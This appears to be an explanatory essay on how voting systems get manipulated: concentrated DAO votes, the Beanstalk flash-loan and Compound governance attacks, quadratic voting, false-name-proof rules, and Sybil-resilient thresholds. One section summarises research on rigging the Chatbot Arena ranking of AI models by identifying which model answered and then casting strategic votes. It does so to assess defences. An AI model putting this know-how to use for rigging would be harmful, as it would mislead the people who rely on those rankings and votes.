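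### Who holds the votes in DAOs

Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, collected votes from 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. On average, the three largest voters cast 68% of the votes on a proposal. Half the weekly observations had 28 voters or fewer.

Delegated votes are at least as concentrated. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, examined 54 DAOs, 52 of which had data on delegates. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 42% of the delegated voting power and the ten largest held 98%. Delegates could reach the quorum in 38 DAOs, and in 24 of those a single delegate could reach it alone. In another 11, the quorum exceeded all the delegated voting power, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated their tokens.

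Low turnout adds to the power of large holders. Median turnout in the same study was 4.3% of all tokens. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of all tokens vote and the small holders among them favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders can still defeat it with 12.6% of all tokens, just over a quarter of those voting. At 4.3% turnout, with the same split among small holders, they would need about 1.1% of all tokens.

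*Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review, cites an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.54% of them, project owners, developers and other contributors had enough votes on average to decide the outcome alone. That share is small, but it doesn't include DAOs controlled by outside investors.

### One large holder against many small ones

Concentrated votes need not do harm, because a large holder also has the most to lose from a bad decision. Han and colleagues modeled when this protection fails, using one large holder, called a whale, and many small ones. A proposal would damage the platform but give the whale a private benefit. All the small holders oppose it, so under majority rule the whale needs half the tokens and must buy any it lacks. Trading costs rise with the square of the amount bought. The whale also bears part of the damage, in proportion to the tokens it held at the start.

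In a simplified version, suppose the proposal does 20 units of damage and the trading costs of buying a share s of all tokens are 100 × s².

| Whale's starting share | Trading cost of reaching 50% | Whale's part of the damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 40% | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 90% | 0 | 18 | 18 |

If the private benefit is worth 12, only the whale who starts with 40% goes ahead. A whale with 10% would have to spend too much to buy control, and a whale with 90% would bear most of the damage.

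The data fit this pattern. Han and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the voters' shares, which gives 1 if one person casts every vote and nearly 0 if thousands cast equal shares. They report that when concentration was one standard deviation (0.27) higher, the platform's deposits grew 3.9 percentage points less per week. That figure uses the slope at zero concentration, but their estimated curve flattens as concentration rises, so around the sample average of 0.32 the same increase goes with growth about 2 points lower. The curve turns upward at 0.67, roughly the level at which one voter casts 82% of the votes.

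To get closer to cause and effect, they looked at airdrops, in which a platform gives tokens away. Votes were less concentrated after airdrops, and the estimates based on this change were in the same direction. But an airdrop also advertises the platform and may attract deposits directly. Madhwal and colleagues found no clear link between concentration and the total market value of a DAO's tokens, but that test covered only 28 DAOs, and market value is not the same as growth.

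Under the model, locking up voters' tokens should help, because a whale who can't sell right after the vote bears more of the damage. On some platforms, holders who lock their tokens for longer get more votes. This is compatible with the proof if weight is proportional to tokens multiplied by time, since splitting tokens among accounts then leaves their total weight unchanged. Platforms that used locking or similar schemes grew 5.6 to 7.2 points faster per week. I doubt that better voting explains all of the faster growth, since these schemes also pay holders a higher return.

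### Counting blocs instead of accounts

Figures for individual accounts can make a DAO look more or less concentrated than it is. One person may own a hundred accounts, and a hundred people may always vote together. Fábrega and colleagues therefore group voters whose interests are aligned and measure how evenly the groups hold the tokens. Their voting-bloc entropy can use several formulas, the simplest of which is

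entropy = −log₂(the largest bloc's share of the tokens)

Ten independent holders with 10% each have an entropy of 3.3. If six of them want the same thing in every vote, the largest bloc has 60% and the entropy falls to 0.74. If one of the ten spreads their tokens over a thousand accounts, the entropy doesn't change, because those accounts all share one owner's interests.

The measure treats people who don't care about the votes as one bloc, which the paper calls the "inactivity whale". Fábrega and colleagues therefore argue that delegation usually spreads power when many holders are inactive, whereas *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) studied 48 DAOs and concluded that delegation helps to concentrate it. Both can be right. If the owners of 90% of tokens are inactive and delegate them equally to five people with different views, the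 largest bloc shrinks from 90% to 18%, but those five now cast 90% of the votes in decisions that hundreds of small holders used to make among themselves.

Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so in practice the method groups people by how they voted on ten successive proposals. Fábrega and colleagues tested it on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary vote to build agreement and then a binding one. As they expected, entropy was lower in the binding votes (0.66) than in the preliminary ones (0.78). But only the binding votes charge a fee, so different people may have taken part. Voters who independently agree that a security hole needs fixing also look like a bloc. The researchers suggest giving such popular proposals less weight, and they warn against using the measure to compare one DAO with another.

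### Beanstalk: votes on borrowed money

Proportional weight protects a vote only if getting tokens is expensive. Beanstalk, a project on the Ethereum blockchain, issued a digital coin that it tried to keep at one dollar, and it gave voting power to people who deposited assets. An emergency procedure let voters carry out a proposal as soon as 24 hours after its submission if two thirds of the voting power supported it.

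In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but hid code that would hand over the project's funds, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). The attacker waited the required 24 hours and on 17 April took a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower takes and repays it within a single blockchain transaction, which is void if the repayment fails.

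According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the loan gave the attacker about 80% of the voting power. In one transaction of more than 20 steps, the attacker deposited the money, voted, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the development team Beanstalk Farms, counts about $77 million in stolen assets other than Beanstalk's own. After the attack, the team switched off voting and paused the project.

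Beanstalk made proposals wait 24 hours but had no holding period for tokens, so tokens deposited seconds before the vote counted in full. Most major DAOs record balances before voting opens, as Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concave is the New Linear*. A loan that lasts for one transaction can't change a balance recorded earlier. Raising the two-thirds pass mark would have protected Beanstalk much less, because the attacker had more votes than it required.

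A delay between approval and execution might also have saved the money. Madhwal and colleagues point out that a delay helps only if somebody notices the problem and has the power to stop the proposal. Beanstalk's team was able to shut voting down, but the theft was over before anyone could react. The firm that had audited the code said afterwards that the attacked version differed from the one it had checked. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed the firm's account.

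### Compound: votes bought on the market

A holding period would not have prevented the dispute at Compound, a lending service whose COMP tokens carry votes. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which asked Compound to invest part of its treasury in a fund it had created.

Two attempts failed. Tally's record of the second, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), lists 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against. Compound used an approval quorum, which counts only yes votes, so the proposal also fell short of the 400,000 needed.

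The third attempt, Proposal 289, was a request for 499,000 COMP for a year, worth about $24 million or 5% of the treasury, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Compound DAO passes $24 million proposal in alleged governance attack*. It passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with only 57 addresses voting, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. In two weeks the yes vote had grown almost sixfold and the no vote by less than a tenth.

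The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reported that the group had been buying tokens on the open market. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* reports that the group also borrowed 118,089 COMP through Compound. If all of those tokens were used to vote yes, they exceeded the winning margin of 48,555.

Compound had no way to veto proposals that had already passed, so its members responded with Proposal 290, which would let a group of community members cancel them. The two sides then reached a truce, and Humpy withdrew the payout proposal before Compound paid out the money.

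Whether this was an attack is debatable. The group followed the rules and its tokens were valid, and its opponents could have bought more tokens or persuaded inactive holders to vote. But the winners were voting money from a common fund into their own project, and the losers owned part of that fund. At the market price, the winning votes represented about $33 million in tokens, which their holders could sell again, while the treasury was worth about $480 million. *SoK* identifies this as a warning sign, because taking control is most attractive when the treasury is worth a lot compared with the tokens that vote.

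A DAO could forbid people to vote on payments to themselves, but anyone who can open new accounts can easily evade the ban. A veto is easier to enforce, but it lets a few people block a change that most token holders want. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* describes it as increasing security but reducing decentralization. Locking the tokens of everyone who voted for a successful proposal would leave the decision with the voters. It would have exposed Humpy's group to any fall in the price of COMP, though the group might have accepted that risk for $24 million.

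### Quadratic voting

Token voting measures how much people own, which may have little to do with how much they care about a question. Quadratic voting is meant to measure how strongly they care by making each additional vote more expensive, so that casting v votes costs v².

| Votes | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Suppose a voter would pay u for their side to win and believes that each extra vote has a chance q of changing the result. Buying v votes brings an expected benefit of q × u × v and costs v². The difference is largest when

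v = q × u / 2

If q is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose 51 people would each pay €2 to win, 49 opponents would each pay €20, and everyone believes that q is 10%. The 51 buy 0.1 votes each and the 49 buy one each, so the minority wins by 49 to 5.1. Under majority rule it would have lost, although it had about ten times as much at stake in total.

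The number of votes people buy is proportional to how much they care only if the cost rises with the square of the number of votes. If v votes cost v³, somebody who cares 100 times as much as another voter buys only 10 times as many votes. If each vote has the same price, people who value a vote above that price buy as many as they can, and everyone else buys none.

Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that as the number of voters grows, quadratic voting comes ever closer to always choosing the option with the higher total value. The organiser returns the money to the voters in equal shares, so the payments are not a loss to the group. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

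- Everybody faces about the same q. Suppose 1,000 people each have €1 at stake and buy 0.005 votes, a total of 5. One opponent with €100 at stake could buy 6 votes for €36 and win. Lalley and Weyl showed that such cases become rare in large electorates, but they could matter in small ones.
- A euro is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, rich voters will look as if they care more.
- People buy votes to change the result, and not for the pleasure of expressing an opinion, which can matter more to them in a large vote.
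- Each person has one account, and voters make no deals.

Organisers can keep richer voters from having more influence by giving everyone an equal budget of credits to spend on a list of questions. A voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one question or 5 on each of four. In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used this method to rank spending bills, with 100 tokens per member. It suited them because the voters were known colleagues and nobody could vote twice. But equal budgets show only how much each question matters to a voter relative to the others, so someone who cares passionately about every bill will cast the same ballot as someone who cares mildly about them all.

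### Splitting a square root

The proof at the start of this section shows why quadratic voting fails when accounts are free. One account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but four accounts with 25 credits each can buy 5 votes each, for a total of 20. Splitting a budget evenly among n accounts multiplies its votes by √n. If the organiser gives each new account 100 free credits, four accounts have 400 credits and can buy 40 votes.

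Some designers hoped that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive. Bennett and colleagues proved that they don't. Choose any balance m at which an account has some voting weight, then divide the tokens into accounts of that size. Twice as many tokens fill twice as many accounts, so the attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to the tokens. A fee for each account lowers the number of votes per token but leaves the growth proportional. For square-root weights, the best plan puts as many tokens in each account as the fee costs, which gives

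votes = tokens / (2 × √fee)

If the fee is 1 token per account, a voter with 10,000 tokens can open 5,000 accounts, put 1 token in each and get 5,000 votes. With a single account, the voter would get 100.

Bennett and colleagues applied the formula to 50 real proposals from five DAOs. On Uniswap, matching the honest voters' total would have cost an average of $302.6 million under ordinary token voting and about $75,000 under quadratic voting. This assumes that each honest voter keeps all their tokens in one account. If they split their tokens too, the system becomes ordinary token voting with extra fees. Bennett and colleagues recommend combining square-root weights with another safeguard, such as a second vote weighted by tokens or a minimum number of supporters with verified identities.

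Verifying identities doesn't stop people from making deals. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each have T tokens and each care about one project. If they vote separately, each project gets √T votes. If both divide their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √(T/2) votes, which is 41% more. With ten cooperating voters and ten projects, each project gets √10, or about 3.2, times as many votes, the same gain one person would get by splitting their tokens across ten accounts.

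### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl adapted the idea in 2018 to share out money for public goods. Donors give to projects, and a matching fund tops up each project until its total equals

(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. If one person gives $100, the project receives only that $100. Organisers with a limited fund scale the payments down.

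Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software, has used the method since 2019, and the formula makes fake donors very profitable. One person who splits $100 across 100 accounts looks like 100 separate supporters. At full matching, the hundredth $1 donor raises the total from $9,801 to $10,000, so, allowing for the $1 donation, a fake identity is worth buying at any price below $198. Gitcoin introduced identity "stamps" to show that donors are real people. Bennett and colleagues warn that well-funded attackers can collect or buy such credentials, which protect a vote only if they cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

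Real people can also exploit the formula, for instance by agreeing to give $1 to one another's projects. Expanding the square gives each pair of donors' contribution to the subsidy as 2 × √(c₁ × c₂), which is $2 for two people who give $1 each. Buterin later proposed limiting the subsidy that any one pair can generate across all projects. This limit reduces the gain from coordination, but it also reduces the subsidy generated by friends who honestly support the same causes.

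Another approach is to choose the voters. Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain, has used selected voters to distribute more than $100 million to useful projects in four rounds. Fábrega and colleagues describe Optimism's plan to compare 100 voters chosen at random with 100 chosen through personal recommendations, using voting-bloc entropy to see which group votes less alike. People who recommend one another probably have more opportunity to make deals, but they may also know more about the projects.

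### Eurovision's paid votes

The Eurovision Song Contest has a simpler way for viewers to express strength of preference: they pay for each vote, and in 2025 they could cast up to 20 per payment method. Each vote has the same price, so a fan who thinks the first is worth the money will often think the twentieth is too. The limit probably reveals less about intensity than a price that rose with each vote would, because people who care a lot and people who care enormously both stop at 20.

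A small group can have a large effect. The top ten songs in each country's public vote receive from 12 points down to 1. Suppose 10,000 viewers in a country cast one vote each and the leading song gets 1,500. If 76 fans of another song, which has no other votes, cast 20 votes each, it gets 1,520 and wins the country's 12 points. The fans can't win it more than 12 points there, however many votes they buy, so a campaign has to find supporters in many countries.

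After complaints about campaigns that urged viewers to use all their votes, the European Broadcasting Union, which organises the contest, changed the rules for 2026. It halved the limit to 10 votes per payment method, brought professional juries back into the semi-finals and restricted promotion by governments and other third parties. In the example, taking first place would now require 151 fans instead of 76. The lower limit also reduces the influence of enthusiasts who belong to no campaign. Because the limit applies to each payment method, a fan with a phone and two bank cards may still be able to cast 30 votes.

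## Bots and people who vote more than once

Opening another account on a website usually takes only a few minutes and a new email address, which is less trouble than getting another bank card to cast more Eurovision votes. Conitzer and Yokoo describe the "New Seven Wonders of the World" poll, which accepted online votes from anyone with an email address. The poll also sold extra votes, but signing up for a second address was much cheaper.

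A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting through extra identities, whatever others do. Majority rule fails this test. Suppose one person prefers A and two people prefer B. If each votes once, B wins 2 to 1. If A's supporter opens two more accounts and votes from all three, A wins 3 to 2. Anyone prepared to open enough accounts can win any majority vote, unless opponents do the same. Weighting votes in proportion to tokens avoids the problem, because dividing tokens among accounts adds no weight. However, most open votes count accounts.

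### If extra votes are free

In 2008 Vincent Conitzer worked out which voting rules are false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by voting more than once, when extra votes are free. His theorem covers rules, including those that use chance, that treat all voters alike and all options alike (the anonymity and neutrality of May's theorem) and never leave anyone worse off for voting than for staying away. With two options, any such rule has to toss a coin unless the voters are unanimous.

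Suppose a voting rule never rewards people for voting twice or for staying at home, and 100 people vote for A while one votes for B. If a second vote for A made A more likely to win, A's first supporter would gain by casting it from a fake account. If it made A less likely to win, an honest second supporter would do better to stay at home. So the second vote for A can't change A's chances, and neither can any later one. A is therefore as likely to win at 100 to 1 as at 1 to 1, and that chance is 50% if the rule treats the options alike.

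The argument doesn't cover the first vote for each side, which may still matter. The best rule available therefore elects an option that gets every vote and tosses a coin otherwise. With more than two options, the best rule picks two at random, regardless of the votes, and applies the same procedure to that pair. On a list of 40 proposals, even everyone's favorite would be in the pair only 5% of the time.

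Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, looked at rules that don't use chance. They also weakened the requirement to rule out only gains from submitting copies of one's own ballot, as someone might do by repeatedly refreshing a web page and choosing the same option. If voting never hurts the voter, such a copy can't change the result, for the same reason as before. The result can then depend only on which ballots people cast, not on how many people cast each one.

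No such rule treats the options alike. Suppose one person votes for A and another for B. If they swap ballots, the winner must stay the same. If the rule treated the options alike, swapping the names of A and B would have to change the winner. But both swaps produce the same pair of ballots, so the winner can't change in one case and stay the same in the other.

This result still allows rules that favour one option, which is normal where there is a status quo. Suppose people vote on several proposals at once, and nobody's opinion of one proposal depends on which others pass. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that if the rule must also resist people who submit several different ballots, each proposal must require either a single yes vote or yes votes from everybody who takes part. The second option gives every voter a veto, as OpenPolitics did for its contributors, so a fake account gives its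 owner no extra power to block a proposal.

Other rules meet the weaker requirement, but some of them are strange. One such rule counts identical ballots once and adopts a proposal if it appears on more than half of the different ballots. Suppose 500 people vote for proposal 1 alone, one person votes for proposal 2 alone, and another votes for proposals 2 and 3. Proposal 2 passes because it is on two of the three different ballots, while proposal 1 fails despite its 500 votes. One person with two accounts could have cast both ballots for proposal 2.

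### If each extra vote has a price

In practice an extra vote always takes some effort. Wagman and Conitzer assume that a person's first vote takes no effort and that each further vote takes effort worth a fraction c of what winning is worth to them. If winning is worth €10 to you and opening another account takes €1.50 worth of effort, c is 0.15. Under this assumption, a rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain more from extra votes than the effort they take.

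With two options, a tie has to give each a 50% chance. One more vote for A may raise A's chance by at most c, because otherwise a supporter would pay for it. A lead of one vote therefore gives A a chance of at most 1/2 + c, a lead of two at most 1/2 + 2c, and so on. The best rule goes right up to this limit:

chance that the leader wins = 1/2 + c × lead, up to a maximum of 1

An option that receives every vote still wins outright. Wagman and Conitzer proved that this rule is false-name-proof and that no other false-name-proof rule gives the leading option a better chance of winning at any tally. With c = 0.15, an option that leads 3 to 2 wins 65% of the time, and one that leads 5 to 2 wins 95% of the time. Once c reaches 0.5, a one-vote lead guarantees a win, as under majority rule.

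Chance affects the result only when the lead is below 1/(2c). Leads that small become rarer as the number of voters grows, so the rule matches the result of an honest majority vote more often. If c is 0.1 and each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, the less popular option wins 24% of the time with 11 voters, 9% with 101 and 3% with 1,001.

The rule is safe only if c is no higher than the true figure for the person with the most to gain, and that figure is hard to know. Suppose another account costs €0.50. If winning is worth €5 to every voter, c is 0.1 and a lead of five votes is decisive. If somebody stands to make €50,000 from a malicious proposal, c is 0.00001 for that person, and the rule has to keep the outcome partly random until the lead reaches 50,000 votes.

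### If a group shares the price

Supporters of the same option can also share the cost of extra votes. Suppose an extra vote costs c = 0.15 and the honest tally is 2 to 2. If only one of A's supporters buys a vote, A's chance of winning rises by 0.15, which only covers the cost. If both buy one, A leads 4 to 2 and wins 80% of the time, so each supporter pays 0.15 and gains 0.30.

To remove this temptation, the rule must not let one more vote raise A's chance of winning by more than c divided by the number of supporters who could split the cost. The table shows how much weaker the best rule becomes when c is 0.15.

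| Votes for A and B | A's chance if people cheat alone | A's chance if groups can share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 65% | 57.5% |
| 4 to 2 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 5 to 2 | 95% | 66% |
| 5 to 1 | 100% | 81% |

In a large vote, the leader's chance under the group rule is approximately

1/2 + c × ln(votes for the leader / votes for the other option)

The chance of winning depends on the ratio of the votes rather than the size of the lead, so a bigger electorate no longer helps. If c is 0.1 and two thirds of a very large electorate support A, A wins only 57% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer proved that for this c, whenever A's support is between one third and two thirds, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in the limit of a large electorate. To be sure of winning, a side would need about 148 times as many votes as its rival.

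The group rule guards against supporters who can commit to paying their shares. A small organised group can do this, but thousands of strangers probably can't, because each would rather let the others pay. A company that wants its product at the top of a list needs no agreement, since it has a single budget and a lot at stake.

### Stars for sale on GitHub

GitHub users can give a project a star, as a bookmark and a sign of approval. Developers often look at star counts when they choose software. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, although GitHub forbids it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that had starred one project and done almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that had starred many of the same projects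 within 30-day periods.

It flagged 6.0 million stars, just under 2% of the total. Popular projects sometimes receive a few fake stars that they never asked for, perhaps because fake accounts star them to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects with a sudden burst of suspect stars, which left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had such a burst.

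Nobody can check directly whether a star is fake, but the program found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects and 57% of the accounts it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of projects and 4% of accounts in random samples. Some may have disappeared for other reasons, such as copyright complaints, and the researchers warn that a few of the remaining projects and accounts could be innocent.

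Most of the projects seem to have been bait for malware, with names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The fake stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After that, it was associated with slightly fewer. Projects that buy stars may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so this doesn't prove that fake stars do lasting harm to the buyer. Even if they do, fake support could still affect a vote with a deadline, because it only has to last until the count.

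### Rigging a ranking of AI models

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, using the formula

chance that A beats B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two models' scores. A high place is valuable publicity for the company that makes the model.

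To cheat, a voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could recognise most of the 22 models they tested with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attack on an offline copy of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the fifth-placed model, which already had 47,703 votes, to first took another 3,127. It also required 206,000 questions, because most pairs don't include the model that the attacker wants to promote. Moving the lowest-ranked model they considered up four places took 381 votes.

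An attacker can succeed with fewer votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, pointed out that every model's score depends on the others, so a vote between two rivals also slightly changes the score of the model the attacker is promoting. In their simulations, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. One small model rose one place over about 27,000 ordinary new votes, and 15 places with rigging.

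Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the scoring formula, which in effect produces a Borda count and so fails Arrow's independence condition. They added up to 10,000 strategic votes to a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Some models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 rose by more than ten. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

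The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast. The site's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same small gain there might take about 100,000. All three teams worked with copies of the data, not the live ranking, and Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The simulations show what an attack would need if the site's defences didn't stop it.

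Fleisig and colleagues also raised models' ranks without any dishonest votes. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask questions only in Hungarian and vote for the better answer each time. This moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. In a second method, they added ten copies of a model that usually lost to the target but did well against the target's rivals, which raised the target from 19th place to 4th. Checking voters' identities would not prevent either method. Giving each language equal weight would help against the first, and limiting how many similar models anyone can enter would help against the second.

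### Raising the price of an account

Huang and colleagues write the cost of attacking the ranking as

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of identifying the models

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number the site allows per account. Without any defences, one account is enough, actions are nearly free, and the whole attack costs about $440. If the site allows 100 questions per account, an attack that needs 206,000 questions also needs 2,060 accounts.

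A site can also make each action more expensive. One proposal is to ignore questions that somebody has already asked, so an attacker would have to pay about $2.20 for each new one. That comes to about $450,000 if all 206,000 questions must be new, but about $7,000 if only the 3,127 votes need new questions.

The table compares four common defences by what an extra vote then costs and whom they keep out.

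| Defence | What an extra vote costs | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA (a puzzle to tell people from programs) | A small fee to a service that solves them | People who struggle with the puzzles |
| Login with a phone number | Another number | People without one, or who want to stay anonymous |
| Limit per internet address | Another connection | People who share one at an office or university |
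| Limit on votes per account | A share of another account | The most active honest voters |

Each of these measures makes it harder to cast thousands of fake votes, but a determined person can still cast a few, which may be enough to decide a close contest.

If voters had to give an official identity number, getting a second vote would be about as hard as getting a stolen identity. Conitzer and Yokoo expect that this requirement would also make most online services fail, because people are very reluctant to hand over such information.

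A site can reduce the intrusion by checking the identities of only some voters. Suppose A leads B by 60 votes to 40. One person's fake votes for A could have changed the result only if that person controlled at least 21 of the 60 accounts. With 20 or fewer, A would have won anyway. The site asks 41 of A's 60 voters to identify themselves, which leaves 19 unchecked. Anyone with 21 accounts has at least two among the 41 and can answer for only one of them. The site drops the accounts that don't answer and repeats the process with the remaining votes.

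The method always requires one more check than the loser has votes. A result of 1,000 to 10 takes 11 checks, but 5,500 to 4,500 takes 4,501. Honest people who refuse to identify themselves lose their votes. The method also doesn't stop real people from agreeing to vote as somebody else tells them.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give every human exactly one credential without revealing who they are. Some scan people's eyes, and others require everyone to show up at the same moment. A second vote then requires another person's credential. If some people will sell theirs for €20, c is €20 divided by the value of winning, so it is high for a vote on a colour scheme and low for a vote on a large treasury. An AI agent could still vote with its owner's credential, but it would have only one vote. The schemes exclude people who can't reach a scanner or don't trust it, and the organisation that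 issues the credentials decides in effect who can vote.

**Links between accounts.** Fake accounts rarely have real friends, so a site with a social network can use the links between accounts to detect them. Somebody can link a thousand fake accounts to one another, but strangers will mostly refuse their requests, so only the owner's real account connects them to everyone else. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule that excludes any account whose links to a set of trusted accounts all run through the same k or fewer people, where k is the largest number of people likely to conspire. Raising k catches bigger conspiracies but excludes more genuine newcomers, who have few friends on the site at first.

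A minimum account age blocks accounts that people open after they hear about a vote, but it also blocks every honest newcomer. It is much less effective against accounts that merchants already hold. In the GitHub study, about a third of the accounts in fake-star campaigns were active for only one day. The others, which worked in groups, stayed active for about as long as ordinary users, so most of them would probably pass an age test. Merchants can also open accounts early and wait.

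If a site finds and discards a share d of fake votes, each fake vote that counts costs 1/(1 − d) times as much. He and colleagues' program caught 76% of the accounts in the known campaign, and at that rate the cost is about four times as high. This helps, but an attacker with a large stake can still pay it.

Huang and colleagues tested a detector that flags voters whose choices differ from those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random on models they didn't care about, but missed those who adapted by following the published ranking on those models. The site could publish a slightly altered ranking to identify voters who copied it, but everyone else would then get a less accurate ranking.

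In data through December 2024, fake accounts on GitHub mostly gave stars and seldom wrote comments or submitted code, which took more effort to fake. AI agents can now easily do both, as the many automated proposals at OpenClaw showed, so detectors that look for accounts with little other activity will probably miss more fake accounts.

No defence removes every fake account, so a site has to choose among imperfect ones. Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, compare defences by how many accounts each voter ends up with, because a defence that lets through more fakes can still be the better one. Suppose 5,200 people prefer A, 4,800 prefer B, and people on both sides are equally likely to open extra accounts. Under one defence, 99% of people have one account and 1% have 100. Under another, half have two accounts and half have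 three. The second lets through about 15,000 fake accounts and the first about 9,900, but A is more likely to win under the second because no small group holds a large share of the votes.

The second defence lets through more fake accounts than the first, about 15,000 against 9,900. But A wins almost every time under the second and only about 79% of the time under the first, because the result under the first depends heavily on which side the hundred or so people with 100 accounts favour. Stopping mass registration is therefore more useful than catching people with a second account, even if it catches fewer fakes in all. If one side has more cheats than the other, the fake votes no longer cancel out, and the site needs a rule that tolerates a known share of fakes.

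## How many fake votes and absent voters a rule can absorb

A site that can't keep out every fake account can still limit the influence of fakes through the pass mark it sets. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) assumes that a known share of the votes is fake, that nobody can tell which ones, and that the status quo is always an option. Conitzer's theorem, under which the best false-name-proof rule mostly decides by coin toss, applies to rules that treat all options alike, so a rule that favours the status quo avoids it.

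They ask two things of a voting rule:

- Safety: a proposal passes only if a majority of the real voters prefer it to the status quo.
- Liveness: however the fake accounts vote, the real voters who take part can pass any proposal by all voting for it.

Safety and liveness are easy to achieve separately, since a rule can be safe by rejecting every proposal or live by passing any proposal that gets a single yes vote.

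### When everybody votes

Suppose 1,000 accounts vote and 100 of them are fake. A majority of the 900 real voters is at least 451. If a proposal needs more than 55% to pass, it needs at least 551 yes votes, so at least 451 real voters must support it even if all the fakes vote yes. In general, if σ is the fake share of the votes, the yes share has to exceed 1/2 + σ/2 to guarantee a majority of real voters.

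The fakes can also vote no, and then the real voters need more than a bare majority to change anything.

| Fake share | Pass mark | Support needed among real voters if all fakes vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 67% | Not even 100% is enough |

When the share of fakes is below one third, the rule is both safe and live. At one third or more, it is still safe, but the fakes can block every proposal. Shahaf and colleagues compare this with Byzantine failures in computing, where a network can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its machines are faulty or malicious.

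Liveness is a weak guarantee. With 30% fakes, a proposal that 90% of the real voters want can still fail.

### Virtual votes for the status quo

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, get the same effect by adding virtual votes for the status quo and then taking a simple majority. If the number of virtual votes is τ times the number of ballots cast, a proposal with yes share y passes when

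y > (1 − y) + τ, which means y > (1 + τ)/2

With 700 ballots and τ = 0.6, the rule adds 420 virtual no votes. A proposal with 561 yes votes and 139 no votes passes by 561 to 559, but one with 560 yes votes ties and fails, so a proposal needs more than 80% of the ballots to pass.

Adding virtual votes for the status quo is equivalent to raising the pass mark on a yes-or-no question, but the two can give different results when there are several rival proposals. Suppose 1,000 accounts vote and 210 of them are fake. Of the real voters, 400 choose proposal A and 390 choose B. The fakes all choose B, so B leads 600 to 400. Stopping B takes at least 600 virtual votes. But if the fakes then switch to the status quo, it has 810 votes, and even all 790 real voters can't outvote it. A pass mark avoids this problem. With 21% fakes, the pass mark is 60.5%, so B fails with 60%, while a proposal that all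 the real voters support passes with 79%.

### When some real voters stay away

Let σ be the share of all accounts that are fake, and μ the share that belong to real voters who don't vote. We assume that every fake account votes, since that is the worst case. Absent voters may hold any views, but the worst case for safety is that they all prefer the status quo.

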